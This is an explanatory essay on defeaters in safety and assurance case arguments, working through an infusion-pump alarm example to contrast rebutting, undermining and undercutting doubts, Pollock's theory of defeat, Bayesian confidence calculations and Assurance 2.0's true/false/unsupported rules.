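# Defeaters in assurance arguments: refuting a claim and weakening it

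## What an assurance argument is and what a defeater attacks

An assurance case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system has some critical property such as safety or security. Engineers usually call it a safety case when the property is safety. A defeater is a stated reason to doubt one of the argument's claims, a piece of its evidence, or the inference from evidence to claim. Assurance cases inform decisions about oil platforms, nuclear plants, aircraft software, medical devices and, lately, advanced AI models, so how an assessor responds to a defeater matters a good deal. People who work on these arguments broadly agree that doubts should be recorded, but they disagree about how much a recorded doubt should change the standing of the claim.

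Stroud (2026), in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, traces assurance cases to Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which set a goal (work should be safe) and left companies to show how they met it. Earlier law had added detailed rules in response to events. In 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and offshore operators must now submit a safety case showing that they have identified the major hazards and reduced the risk to people to as low as is reasonably practicable. Since the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, higher-risk residential buildings in the UK also need what amounts to a safety case.

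Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, identify at least two audiences for an assurance case. Developers use it to satisfy themselves that the system is safe, which requires going through every part of it. Evaluators and certifiers use it to decide on deployment or recommend a decision. They do not rebuild the argument, but they need to understand why the system is safe, follow the argument as a whole and examine a few places of particular interest closely. An open doubt is tolerable while the developers are still building the case, but not when the evaluators give their final judgement. The software company BlackBerry QNX says that it prepared six assurance cases for its operating system between 2010 and 2016, and that each satisfied the auditors who issued its safety certificates.

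An assurance case can only set out reasons for trust that already exist in the system's design. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems built on machine learning may have no such reasons, because they lack the structure that would supply them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) nonetheless applies their method, Assurance 2.0, to an argument that an AI model lacks the ability to do harm through cyber misuse.

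### The tree of claims

An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The top claim of its safety case might be "the pump is safe to use on a hospital ward". An argument step links this parent claim to several subclaims, say one for each hazard: the pump never delivers too much of the drug, it lets no air into the line, and a stoppage never goes unnoticed. Each subclaim is the parent claim of a further step, and this continues until the argument reaches evidence, such as test results or the findings of a design review. The argument forms a tree with the top claim as its root.

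The step from the hazards to the top claim holds only if somebody has found all the hazards. That condition is a sideclaim, a claim that states when a step holds. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, concede that logic doesn't require separating sideclaims from ordinary premises. They separate them because these conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt, and a reviewer can examine them more easily when they are stated separately.

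At the bottom of the tree, Assurance 2.0 divides the use of evidence into two steps. The evidence first supports a claim about something measured, such as "the alarm sounded in every bench test". That claim then supports a claim about something useful, such as "the alarm works". The inference from the first claim to the second is easy to overlook, and several kinds of doubt can arise about it.

Engineers draw these trees in several notations. Goal Structuring Notation, which Tim Kelly and his colleagues developed at the University of York, shows claims as rectangles, evidence as circles and the strategy behind a step as a parallelogram. Claims-Argument-Evidence, developed by the consultancy Adelard, records the reasoning in an argument node between each claim and its support. Assurance 2.0 builds on this notation. Eliminative Argumentation, from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie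 Mellon University, includes doubts in the diagram and builds support for a claim by removing them.

### Rebutting, undermining, undercutting

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, wrote the typical step of an assurance argument as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …". E is the evidence, C is the claim, and the letters after "unless" are the defeaters. The dots at the end are deliberate, because nobody can list every exception in advance. They then sorted defeaters by what they attack:

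- A rebutting defeater attacks the claim. It is a reason to believe that the claim itself is false.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, or some other premise on which the claim rests.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. It grants the evidence and gives a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim.

The scheme has an older history in philosophy. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Stephen Toulmin objected that formal logic misdescribes everyday reasoning, and he included "rebuttals" in his account of practical arguments, meaning conditions that would overturn the conclusion. John Pollock, who studied defeasible reasoning (reasoning whose conclusions later information can overturn), distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeaters. Goodenough and colleagues took the category of undermining defeaters from Henry Prakken.

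In their example, adapted from Toulmin, the argument is that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. If Harry has renounced his citizenship, the conclusion is false, wherever he was born. If both his parents were foreigners with no settled status in Bermuda, being born there did not make him British, though he may have become British later by another route. If Harry was really born in London, the premise is false, but the conclusion may well be true. The second and third defeaters, which are undercutting and undermining respectively, remove a reason for believing that Harry is British but give no reason to believe that he is not.

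A defeater starts as a conjecture. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, call a defeater that nobody has yet investigated a "doubt", and they allow it to be as vague as a suspicion that something is missing. Investigation makes it more precise and then confirms or refutes it. In their notation, a defeater may point to any node in the tree: a claim, an argument node, a piece of evidence, or another defeater. They compare a defeater in an argument to a hazard in a system. An engineer investigating a defeater also sometimes finds a real hazard that the safety analysis had missed.

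### The alarm example

A small part of the pump's case illustrates all three kinds of defeater. The claim is "the pump's alarm sounds whenever flow stops", and the evidence is a record of successful tests. A reviewer raises three doubts.

| Defeater | Content | What it attacks | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Flow stopped once and the alarm stayed silent. | The claim | Rebutting |
| D2 | The tests ran on an older version of the software. | The inference from the tests to the claim | Undercutting |
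| D3 | Someone recorded the test results wrongly. | The evidence | Undermining |

If D1 is true, the claim is false, because a single silent stoppage contradicts the word "whenever". The pump is then faulty as well as the argument, so somebody has to repair the alarm or narrow the claim. If D3 is true, the technician ticked the wrong boxes and the reviewer has lost a reason to believe that the alarm works, but it might still work perfectly. If D2 is true, the record may be accurate and the old software may have passed every test, but patients will depend on the new software, which the record does not cover.

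Not everyone would classify D2 as undercutting. Goodenough and colleagues list "the test results are not for the current system" among their undermining defeaters. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), do the same with a similar doubt about a keypad, that the design the experts reviewed is not the current one. The classification depends on how the evidence is worded. If the evidence is "the current software passed its tests", D2 makes that statement false and so undermines it. If the evidence is a record of tests, as it is here, D2 leaves the record intact and challenges only the step from the record to the claim. In terms of Assurance 2.0's two moves, D3 disputes what was measured, while D2 disputes the step from the measurement to the conclusion. D3 does not raise the same difficulty, since the keypad example also classes a similar doubt, that user logs "were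 recorded inaccurately", as undermining.

Reviewers of real cases run into the same problem. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński (2015), in *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments*, studied an assurance case for an infusion pump with over 600 elements, 96 of them claims. Their reviewer used a finer version of the scheme, which splits undercutting into three subtypes, and found 127 defeaters. (The case was a research draft with deliberate gaps, so we can infer little from the number about finished cases.) The reviewer was supposed to label each defeater on finding it, but this was hard, especially for doubts about inference. A scenario in which the claim fails looks like counterevidence, but it may come from an inference rule that is incomplete for that context. The reviewer also found defeaters more efficiently by searching freely than by going down the list of types. At least in this one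 review, that counts against using the three targets to search for defeaters, but less against using them to ask what a defeater would change if it were true, which is the use that matters for D1 to D3.

### Confidence and the chance of failure

Confidence is the degree to which an assessor believes that a claim is true. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report expresses it as a subjective probability, a number between 0 and 1 representing a considered judgement. Goodenough and colleagues also define confidence as belief, but measure it by the doubts that an assessor has identified and removed. The 2025 study of frontier AI safety cases found it challenging to put any number on confidence.

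A confidence figure is also easy to misread. Suppose an assessor is 93% confident that the pump is safe, meaning that it has no fault that could lead to a critical failure. The remaining 7% is the probability the assessor gives to the pump having such a fault. It is not the pump's chance of failing, because a pump with a fault may work correctly for years before the circumstances that trigger the fault arise.

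Bloomfield and Rushby connect the two quantities with a short calculation in their 2022 report. Consider a single demand, meaning an occasion on which the system has to act; for the alarm, that is a stoppage of flow. A system either has a critical fault or has none, and by their definitions one without a fault cannot fail critically. The whole chance of failure therefore comes from the possibility that the system is faulty:

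P(failure on a demand) = P(failure on a demand, if faulty) × (1 − confidence)

If a faulty pump would fail on one demand in a thousand, and we are 93% confident that the pump has no fault, the probability of failure on a given demand is 0.001 × 0.07 = 0.00007, or about 7 failures in 100,000 demands. It would be 7% only if a faulty pump failed on every demand. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that this calculation is simplified, because a full treatment has to justify estimating the two factors separately.

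Industries have relied on the two factors very differently. On Bloomfield and Rushby's reading, early nuclear regulators in effect set confidence to zero and demanded enough random testing to show that the system would fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. If they had accepted a confidence of 0.9, testing to one in 100 would have given the same overall figure at much lower cost. Aircraft regulation, by contrast, seems to assume that a faulty system will fail, and requires a catastrophic failure probability of no more than one in a billion. Confidence would then have to exceed 0.999999999, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "completely implausible". They go on to build a different model to explain why airliners are as safe as they are.

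A claim can also include a probability of failure. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, gives the example of a system considered acceptably reliable if its probability of failure on demand is below 0.001, with 99% statistical certainty. An assessor's confidence that this claim is true is separate from both numbers in it, and may be well below 99%, for instance because nobody can show that the testers picked their tests at random from real operating conditions.

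The wording of the alarm claim matters for the same reason. "Sounds whenever flow stops" is false of an alarm that misses one stoppage in 10,000, even if a hospital would find that alarm useful. If the claim is instead "sounds in at least 99.9% of stoppages", it allows for a single silent stoppage. D1 then no longer proves the claim false and is at most a reason to believe it somewhat less.

An assessor who was 93% confident in the original claim now faces the three doubts. If D1 is confirmed, there seems to be nothing left to weigh. D2 is harder to judge because the new version may have changed only the colours on the display, or it may have rewritten the code that triggers the alarm, and an assessor would presumably want to treat these cases differently. D3 might concern one doubtful entry or the whole record. The assessor could respond with a verdict, holding that the claim is unsupported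 until somebody repeats the tests, or with a degree, lowering the 93%. How much should each doubt change the assessment, and is the right response a verdict or a degree?

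## The difference between refuting a claim and weakening it

A defeater's target does not determine its force, meaning how much damage it does. A rebutting defeater can be weak even though it attacks the claim itself. Suppose a nurse recalls that an older pump from the same manufacturer once stopped without sounding its alarm. That is a reason to believe that this pump's alarm will also miss a stoppage, but it would hardly change the mind of a reviewer who has a long record of successful tests. An undercutting defeater can do far more damage. If the new software shares no alarm code with the version that the technicians tested (D2), the test record gives no reason to trust the new alarm, although the alarm may still work perfectly.

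A claim can therefore lose all its support without anyone refuting it. Only D1, the silent stoppage, could refute the alarm claim, meaning show that it is false; D2 and D3 can only weaken it. Lawyers have long distinguished total from lesser defeat in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1949 that in exceptional circumstances judges cannot apply a legal principle, or must apply it in a weakened form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* likewise allows that a justified belief may later become less justified, or wholly unjustified.

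### Uncertain defeaters and partial defeaters

A doubt may weaken a claim only slightly because the assessor is unsure whether the defeater is true, or because the defeater is true but removes only part of the support. These reasons are unrelated and call for different responses. For example, the defeater might be that the technicians tested an old version of the software. If nobody knows which version they tested, somebody can look it up. An assessor who already knows it was the old version needs new tests or an analysis of what changed between the versions.

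Some arithmetic makes the difference clearer. It needs one new quantity, the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that a working alarm would produce a clean test record 95% of the time (the test rig sometimes misses a beep) and a defective alarm would produce one 5% of the time. The ratio is then 0.95/0.05 = 19. Bayes' theorem gives the effect on confidence:

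odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

An assessor who starts with a confidence of 0.5 has odds of 1 to 1. The clean record raises the odds to 19 to 1, which is a confidence of 19/20 = 0.95.

Now suppose the assessor learns for certain that D2 is true and that the old software has nothing to do with the new. A clean record is then equally probable whether or not the new alarm works, so the ratio falls to 1 and her confidence returns to 0.5. She returns to 0.5 only because she started there. If she had started at 0.8, perhaps because the design is simple, the record would have raised her confidence to about 0.987 and D2 would have returned it to 0.8.

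If she thinks there is a probability of 0.2 that D2 is true, she has to average over the two possibilities:

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86

Suppose instead that D2 is certainly true but the update left most of the alarm code unchanged. The old record still supports the claim, but less strongly, with a ratio of, say, 4. Confidence is then 4/5 = 0.80.

D1 works differently because it contradicts the claim. If D1 is certain, confidence in the claim is 0. If D1 has a probability of 0.2, and confidence should be 0.95 if D1 is false, then overall confidence is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. An assessor who was 95% confident in the claim could not consistently have given D1 a probability above 0.05 at the time, since D1 implies that the claim is false. Something new, such as an incident report from a ward, must have raised D1's probability. While that probability stays at 0.2, confidence in the claim cannot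 exceed 0.8, however many tests the alarm passes.

| What the assessor believes | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| No defeater applies | 19/(19 + 1) | 0.95 |
| D2 is certain and removes all the support | 1/(1 + 1) | 0.50 |
| D2 has probability 0.2 and would remove all the support | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.86 |
| D2 is certain and cuts the ratio to 4 | 4/(4 + 1) | 0.80 |
| D1 is certain | | 0 |
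| D1 has probability 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0 | 0.76 |

The figures 0.86 and 0.80 describe very different situations. At 0.86, checking the version number will take the assessor up to 0.95 or down to 0.5, whereas at 0.80 there is nothing left to check. Both sources of weakening can also be present at once. For example, a probability of 0.2 that D2 is true, combined with a ratio of 4 if it is, gives 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.92.

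The nurse's recollection can be treated the same way. If her story is twice as probable when this alarm is defective as when it works, it halves the odds from 19 to 9.5, and confidence falls from 0.95 to about 0.90. Even if we take her story as certainly true, this rebutting defeater lowers confidence less than a 20% chance of D2 does.

### Pollock's theory of defeat

Pollock approached defeat without this probabilistic machinery. He was designing OSCAR, a computer architecture for reasoning agents, and needed a procedure for working out which conclusions survive when arguments conflict. Pollock (2001) defines undercutting precisely in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*. If P is a defeasible reason for Q, an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that P would be true only if Q were true, or more briefly, a reason to think that P does not guarantee Q. In his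 example, an object looks red, but red lights are shining on it. The lights mean that looking red is no longer a good reason to think the object is red, but they are no reason to think it isn't, since red things look red in red light too.

Pollock held that every defeater either rebuts or undercuts. In his scheme, a doubt about the evidence, such as D3, would attack an earlier inference, from what the technician wrote down to what happened in the tests. His definitions specify what a defeater attacks but not how strong it is, so he needed a separate account of what a weak defeater does.

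In Pollock's earlier account, developed in *Justification and Defeat* (1994) and a 1995 book, every conclusion is either defeated or undefeated. In simple cases, a conclusion is undefeated if everything it rests on is undefeated and all its defeaters are defeated. The 1995 book also considers arguments of unequal strength. There, a defeater at least as strong as the argument it attacks defeats the argument, and a weaker one leaves it unchanged.

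Pollock abandoned this view because of some lottery examples. In the first, exactly one of ten tickets will win. Ticket 1 has a chance of one in a million, and each of the others has a chance of 0.111111. It seems reasonable to conclude that ticket 1 will lose. But there is a counterargument that some ticket must win, and each of the other nine will probably lose, so ticket 1 will win. Pollock rated any argument by its weakest link, meaning its weakest premise or inference. The weakest link in the counterargument is a premise like "ticket 2 will lose", which has a probability of only 0.888889. The original argument rests on a probability of 0.999999, so it is clearly stronger by this measure.

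In the second lottery there are 10,000 tickets. Ticket 1 still has a one in a million chance of winning, and each of the others now has a chance of 0.000011. The counterargument has the same form as before, with its weakest link now at 0.999989. It is still weaker than the argument that ticket 1 will lose, so under the all-or-nothing rule that conclusion is as well justified as before. Pollock found this unbelievable, because ticket 1 is only eleven times less likely to win than any other ticket, and we could say almost the same thing about all of them. He concluded that a defeater too weak to defeat a conclusion can still lower its degree of justification, and he called such defeaters diminishers.

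To find out by how much, he looked for a function J(x, y) giving the justification that remains when an argument of strength x meets a defeater of strength y. He imposed these conditions:

- J(x, 0) = x. Without a defeater the argument keeps its full strength.
- J(x, y) = 0 if y ≥ x. A defeater at least as strong as the argument destroys it.
- J(x + e, y + e) = J(x, y) for any e ≥ 0. Adding the same amount to both sides changes nothing.

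When x is greater than y, the last condition lets us subtract y from both values, so J(x, y) = J(x − y, 0), which is x − y. The rule is therefore to subtract the defeater's strength from the argument's strength and stop at zero. This rule depends almost entirely on the last condition, which Pollock calls a linearity assumption. He adopts it because it settles cases that weaker conditions leave open, and he gives no separate argument for it.

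Strengths can't be subtracted as plain probabilities, because 0.999999 − 0.888889 is only about 0.11, far too low for the first lottery. Pollock instead measures the strength of a reason based on a probability r as log(r/(1 − r)), the logarithm of the odds. If r is below 0.5, the strength is zero. Subtracting these logarithms is equivalent to dividing the odds. In the ten-ticket lottery, dividing odds of about 1,000,000 to 1 by odds of 8 to 1 leaves about 125,000 to 1, a probability of 0.999992. In the 10,000-ticket lottery, only 11 to 1 remains, a probability of 0.9167. Pollock thinks the first probability is high enough for believing that ticket 1 will lose, but the second isn't.

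Pollock's stated reason for changing scales appears to rest on a sign error. In the originally published paper he used log(0.5/(1 − r)), which he dropped because he calculated that it led to an impossible value of r = −4.5. With the sign corrected, the old scale gives about 0.955 for the larger lottery, which is a valid probability. Someone who required 0.95 before believing anything would therefore reach opposite verdicts on the two scales, and Pollock's reason doesn't show which scale to use.

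Using the lotteries to support a claim about confidence also raises a problem. Ticket 1's chance of winning is one in a million in both lotteries, so anyone betting on it should treat them alike, and betting on the figure of 0.9167 would be ruinous. The lotteries differ in whether it makes sense to single out ticket 1 and simply believe that it will lose. The examples may well show that weak counterarguments affect what we should accept outright, but not that the same rule gives the right degree of confidence.

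*Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification*, a later paper by Pollock, gives a more ordinary example. A professional forecaster who is right 90% of the time predicts rain. Smith, who forecasts from the pain in his bunion and is right 80% of the time, predicts no rain. Pollock thinks we might still be weakly justified in expecting rain, but much less than if Smith had said nothing. If Smith were right 89% of the time, we wouldn't be justified even weakly. The 2001 rule fits these judgements, since dividing the odds leaves about 0.69 in the first case and 0.53 in the second. Bayes' theorem gives the same numbers if rain was as likely as not beforehand and the two forecasters' errors are independent.

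Pollock's rule and the averaging calculation no longer agree when the defeater undercuts. Suppose the assessor's argument for the alarm claim has a strength equivalent to 0.95, and her reason for believing D2 has a strength equivalent to 0.8. Pollock's rule divides the odds, 19 by 4, which gives 4.75 to 1, or about 0.83. Averaging gives 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.59. If D2's probability is 0.2, it has no strength on Pollock's scale and the claim stays at 0.95, whereas averaging lowers it to 0.86. Pollock's rule ignores D2 here because it weighs arguments against each other, and a suspicion that is probably wrong is not an argument for the thing suspected. That seems a serious limitation for assurance, where most doubts start out as suspicions that are probably wrong and an assessor still has to worry about them.

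Pollock also lets a rebutting and an undercutting defeater combine, which he calls collaborative defeat. Suppose an insurer knows that Helen is a woman and that women drivers have a 0.03 chance of an accident within a year. The insurer is slightly less sure that she is a reckless driver, and reckless women drivers have a 0.1 chance. Her recklessness supports the rival figure of 0.1 and also undercuts the inference from the broader group. Each of these defeaters is a little weaker than the original argument, because each depends on the less certain fact. We get the right answer, 0.1, only by adding their strengths. For the alarm, an undercutter with odds of 6 to 1 or a rebutter with odds of 5 to 1 would, on its own, leave the claim at between 0.75 and 0.8. Together they amount to 30 to 1 and defeat an argument of 19 to 1.

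Two independent undercutters don't add up in this way, and only the stronger one counts. Pollock denies that separate reasons for the same conclusion accumulate. When two witnesses agree, he says, our confidence rises because we know that agreeing witnesses are usually right. If we knew both were jokers, their agreement might even lower it. A reviewer with a dozen doubts about the same inference would therefore have to treat them together as no worse than the strongest one, unless she knew something about how such doubts combine.

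Pollock refused to treat justification as probability, partly because the probability calculus gives every necessary truth a probability of 1, so we would have been fully justified in believing Fermat's last theorem before anybody proved it. Likewise, a correct program would deserve full confidence on every mathematical point before anyone had checked one. This objection counts against using the calculus to describe what a real assessor is entitled to believe, but much less against using it to work out how D2 affects a test result, where no undiscovered proof is involved.

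Spohn (2002), in *A brief comparison of Pollock's defeasible reasoning and ranking functions*, also objects that Pollock's theory describes a computation but cannot justify its own basic rules of inference. Spohn's ranking functions are meant to provide that justification and to reproduce many of Pollock's results. The objection has some force against the subtraction rule, which rests on a linearity assumption and on intuitions about examples. Pollock endorsed the rule only "at least provisionally" in the later paper. It is much harder to reject his more general point that a defeater almost as strong as an argument should have some effect on that argument.

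### Full and partial defeat in probability theory

In probability theory, we can define an undercutting defeater by its effect on the support the evidence gives. We measure support by the likelihood ratio, and compare the ratio without the defeater to the ratio assuming the defeater is true. For the alarm, the ratio without D2 is 19. The defeat is full if the ratio given D2 is 1, because the record then no longer favours the claim, and partial if it is 4.

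An undercutting defeater can also push the ratio below 1, leaving the assessor less confident than before seeing the evidence. Suppose an indicator on the test rig lit up in every test, and the assessor then learns that it was wired backwards, so that it lights when the alarm is silent. The record of the tests is still accurate, but it now counts heavily against the alarm. If the ratio becomes 1/19, an assessor whose confidence started at 0.5 ends at 0.05.

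On this approach, a rebutting defeater lowers the probability of the claim directly and doesn't depend on the evidence offered for it. The same fact can both undermine the evidence and rebut the claim. If the technicians tested the old version of the alarm because the new one kept failing, the test record loses its relevance and the assessor gains a reason to think the new alarm is defective.

An undercutter can remove a claim's original support without lowering overall confidence in the claim, so it should not be defined as anything that lowers confidence once the evidence is in. Suppose the assessor learns that the tests ran on the old version and that the new version uses an alarm module with an excellent record in other pumps. The test record is now worthless, but the module's record might by itself justify a confidence of 0.95. Her confidence would then be the same as before, although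 the tests no longer support it. A reviewer who looked only at the number would miss that the case now rests on the module's record, which the written argument may not mention.

The definition also depends on how we measure support. There is good reason to prefer the likelihood ratio here to the increase in confidence, which is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 in the original example. Suppose the assessor learns, before seeing any tests, that the alarm's designers have a fine reputation, and this raises her starting confidence to 0.9. A clean record with the same likelihood ratio of 19 then raises her confidence to about 0.994, an increase of only 0.094. If we measure support by the increase, the designers' good reputation has undercut the tests. That is absurd, because the tests discriminate between working and defective alarms as well as they did before, and the likelihood ratio is still 19. This doesn't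 prove that the likelihood ratio is the best measure for every purpose.

### Why updating can make undercutting impossible

These definitions compare probabilities with and without a defeater. An assessor also has to update her probabilities as she learns, and the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg found a difficulty with this. The usual Bayesian rule for learning is conditionalization, in which a claim's new probability after learning some evidence is its old probability given that evidence. Richard Jeffrey generalised this rule to cover experience that makes a proposition more probable without making anything certain. The proposition takes its new probability, and other probabilities change only as a consequence. Both rules are rigid, meaning that they don't change the probability of other things given the proposition that the experience bears on.

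Weisberg argued in 2009 that neither rule allows undercutting defeat of beliefs that come directly from experience. In the example Miller discusses in reply, a person looks at a bike and forms a belief about its colour. Before he looks, the bike's colour and the soundness of his colour vision are independent, so learning about one would not change his confidence about the other. Rigidity preserves that independence when he looks. If he later learns that his colour vision is impaired, his confidence about the bike's colour therefore stays the same.

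The same thing happens to the assessor if she reads the test record and simply raises her confidence in the alarm claim from 0.5 to 0.95. Suppose D2 has a probability of 0.2 and was independent of the claim beforehand. By rigidity, its probability given that the claim is true is still 0.2, so the probability that both are true is now 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. When she then learns that D2 is true, and so that the technicians tested the wrong software, her confidence in the claim is 0.19/0.2 = 0.95, the same as before.

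The calculation earlier in this section avoided the problem because it treated the test record as evidence in its own right. It specified in advance how strongly the record would support the claim if D2 were false (a ratio of 19) and if D2 were true (a ratio of 1). The claim and D2 are independent before the assessor sees the record but not afterwards, because how much she should trust the claim then depends on D2. Learning that D2 is true returns her confidence to 0.5, as it should.

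This works for written records. It helps less with evidence that nobody can state separately from the belief it produces, such as an experienced inspector's impression that a pump sounds right, or with defeaters that nobody thought of when assigning the probabilities. Miller replies to Weisberg that conditionalization is only one part of the Bayesian account of learning from perception, and that the other part need not preserve independence. Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, accepts that the two standard rules fail. He thinks they don't cover evidence whose meaning depends on the theory one holds, and he proposes a rule that does and that includes conditionalization as a special case. Rescorla argues that Kolmogorov's more general notion of conditional probability helps to model defeat in many different circumstances.

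Weisberg's argument shows that an assessor who records too little can lose the ability to respond to an undercutter. If a case contains only the figure 0.95, without the evidence behind it or the conditions under which that evidence counts, a later reviewer cannot tell from the figure how far D2 should lower it. None of this suggests that probabilities cannot represent undercutting.

### Acceptance thresholds

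Someone must eventually decide whether the hospital may use the pump, and a degree of confidence does not settle that by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* separates full belief, which a person either has or lacks, from partial belief, which comes in degrees. The simplest way to get from partial to full belief is to set a fixed threshold and accept the claim only if confidence reaches it. In Pollock's later paper, a conclusion is justified outright only if its degree of justification passes a threshold set by the context rather than by logic alone. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly require the weight of the evidence at the bottom of an assurance argument to cross "some threshold" before it supports a claim.

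Before anyone raises a doubt, confidence in the alarm claim is 0.95, so the claim passes a threshold of 0.9. If D2 would remove all the support and has a probability of 0.05, confidence is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.9275, and the claim still passes. If D2 has a probability of 0.2, confidence is 0.86 and the claim fails. The kind of doubt and its effect if true are the same in both cases, but in the second the graded loss of confidence is large enough to change the verdict.

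We can work out how probable each doubt may be before the verdict changes.

| What the doubt would do if true | Confidence when its probability is p | Highest p at which the claim passes |
|---|---|---|
| Refute the claim (D1) | 0.95 − 0.95p | about 0.05 |
| Remove all the support (D2) | 0.95 − 0.45p | about 0.11 |
| Cut the likelihood ratio to 4 (a partial D2) | 0.95 − 0.15p | about 0.33 |

A claim with this much support can tolerate a complete undercutter at roughly twice the probability of a refutation, and a partial undercutter at about three times the probability of a complete one. These limits depend on the starting confidence of 0.5 and on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, the claim would pass with D2 at a probability of 0.2. At 0.95, any doubt, however improbable, would make the claim fail.

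A claim can fail the threshold without being refuted. At 0.86, the assessor still thinks the claim is very probably true but declines to rely on it. After D1, she would have to deny it. A record of "not accepted" covers both cases, though the engineers need only check a version number in the first and must repair an alarm in the second.

Reviewers who check doubts against a threshold one at a time can also pass a claim that should fail. Suppose there are three independent doubts like D2, each with a probability of 0.05 and each enough to remove all the support. Each alone leaves confidence at 0.9275, so the claim passes and a reviewer could set that doubt aside. But the probability that all three are false is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.857. Together they lower confidence to 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.857, or about 0.886, and the claim fails.

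## Defeaters in a logic of true, false and unsupported

A claim that falls below a confidence threshold may be false or may merely lack support. Assurance 2.0 distinguishes these cases by labelling each claim true, false or unsupported. A claim is unsupported if nobody has shown it to be either true or false.

In Assurance 2.0, most defeaters that succeed make a claim unsupported. A claim becomes false only if an exact defeater negates it or strong evidence contradicts it. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes qualitative defeaters as having a "binary effect", meaning that they either refute their target or leave it unchanged. This description doesn't fit Assurance 2.0, but it is roughly true of Goal Structuring Notation. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, a claim in that notation is either true or refuted, a large X marks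 the refuted ones, and experts judge informally how much of the rest of the argument is affected.

### Indefeasible soundness

The rules are strict because *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires an argument to be indefeasibly sound. An argument is valid if its claims fit together logically, and sound if the people who examine it also find every step and every use of evidence well justified. It is indefeasibly sound if, in addition, no credible new information would change that judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby also calculate a numerical confidence, but their primary criteria remain the logical verdict and the search for doubts.

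*The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) takes its standard from epistemology. It starts with an example of Bertrand Russell's. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes, correctly, that it is two o'clock. But the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, yet she hardly knows the time, because she never ruled out a stopped clock. Many philosophers respond that a belief is adequately justified only if it has no defeaters. Rushby adopts this standard but, allowing for human limits, requires only that we cannot imagine any new information that would make us retract our belief in the case.

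One objection to requiring an indefeasible case is the work of investigating every potential defeater. Rushby replies that if a case is indefeasible, its developers will already have considered most new objections and recorded the answers, so reviewers can dismiss them quickly. This seems right about a finished case, but it doesn't reduce the work needed to finish one. Another objection is that nobody can know they have thought of everything. Rushby considers this strictness the purpose of the standard, since it forces developers to argue that they have. The standard still depends on what people can imagine, so an unimaginative team will find it easier to meet.

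### The rules

Claims get their statuses from the bottom of the tree upwards. The software treats each argument step as sound by default, and a reviewer who disagrees attaches a defeater to that step. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this to having reviewers tick a box at every step, because a defeater also records the reason for the disagreement.

| Element | Condition | Resulting status |
|---|---|---|
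| Assumption | Someone has marked and justified it | True |
| Claim with no argument beneath it | | Unsupported |
| Defeater accepted as a residual risk | Someone has marked and justified it | The defeater counts as false |
| Reference to a separate subcase | The subcase has an assessed top claim | The same as that claim; otherwise unsupported |
| Evidence for a measured claim | The evidence is present | True; otherwise unsupported |
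| Step from a measured claim to a useful one | The measured claim and any sideclaim are true | True if the evidence is strongly positive, false if strongly negative; otherwise unsupported |
| Ordinary step, including a conjunctive decomposition | All subclaims and any sideclaim are true | True; otherwise unsupported |
| Disjunctive decomposition | At least one subclaim and any sideclaim are true | True; otherwise unsupported |
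| Exploratory defeater | The defeater is false | The affected claim keeps the status it would otherwise have |
| | The defeater is true or unsupported | The affected claim is unsupported |
| Exact defeater | The defeater is false | The claim is true |
| | The defeater is true | The claim is false |
| | The defeater is unsupported | The claim is unsupported |

A defeater that points to a claim affects that claim. If it points to an argument step or a piece of evidence, it affects that node's parent claim. An exploratory defeater overrides all other support, so even a claim with an excellent argument beneath it is unsupported while the defeater remains.

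Doubt could reasonably spread downwards too, because if the top of an argument defines "safe" badly, everything below it may establish the wrong thing. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge this, but think that only people can work out which parts of a contested argument need changing. Their rules are meant to check validity and to direct attention to the parts most likely to need it.

### Why a successful defeater makes a claim unsupported

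An exploratory defeater can be only loosely connected to its target, as in "the justification for this step is inadequate". If that is true, the claim no longer has a supporting argument, but the claim itself may still be true. Bloomfield and colleagues don't require any particular logical relation between the defeater and the claim. A person judges that the defeater, if true, would matter. The software can't check that judgement because the claims are in ordinary English, which it does not interpret.

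Their aim is also narrower than Pollock's, because they only want to know which parts of a case are contested, not what to believe about them. They expect a confirmed defeater to be short-lived, since the developers should respond by repairing the argument and perhaps the system. There is therefore little point in calculating exactly what follows from the argument before it is repaired.

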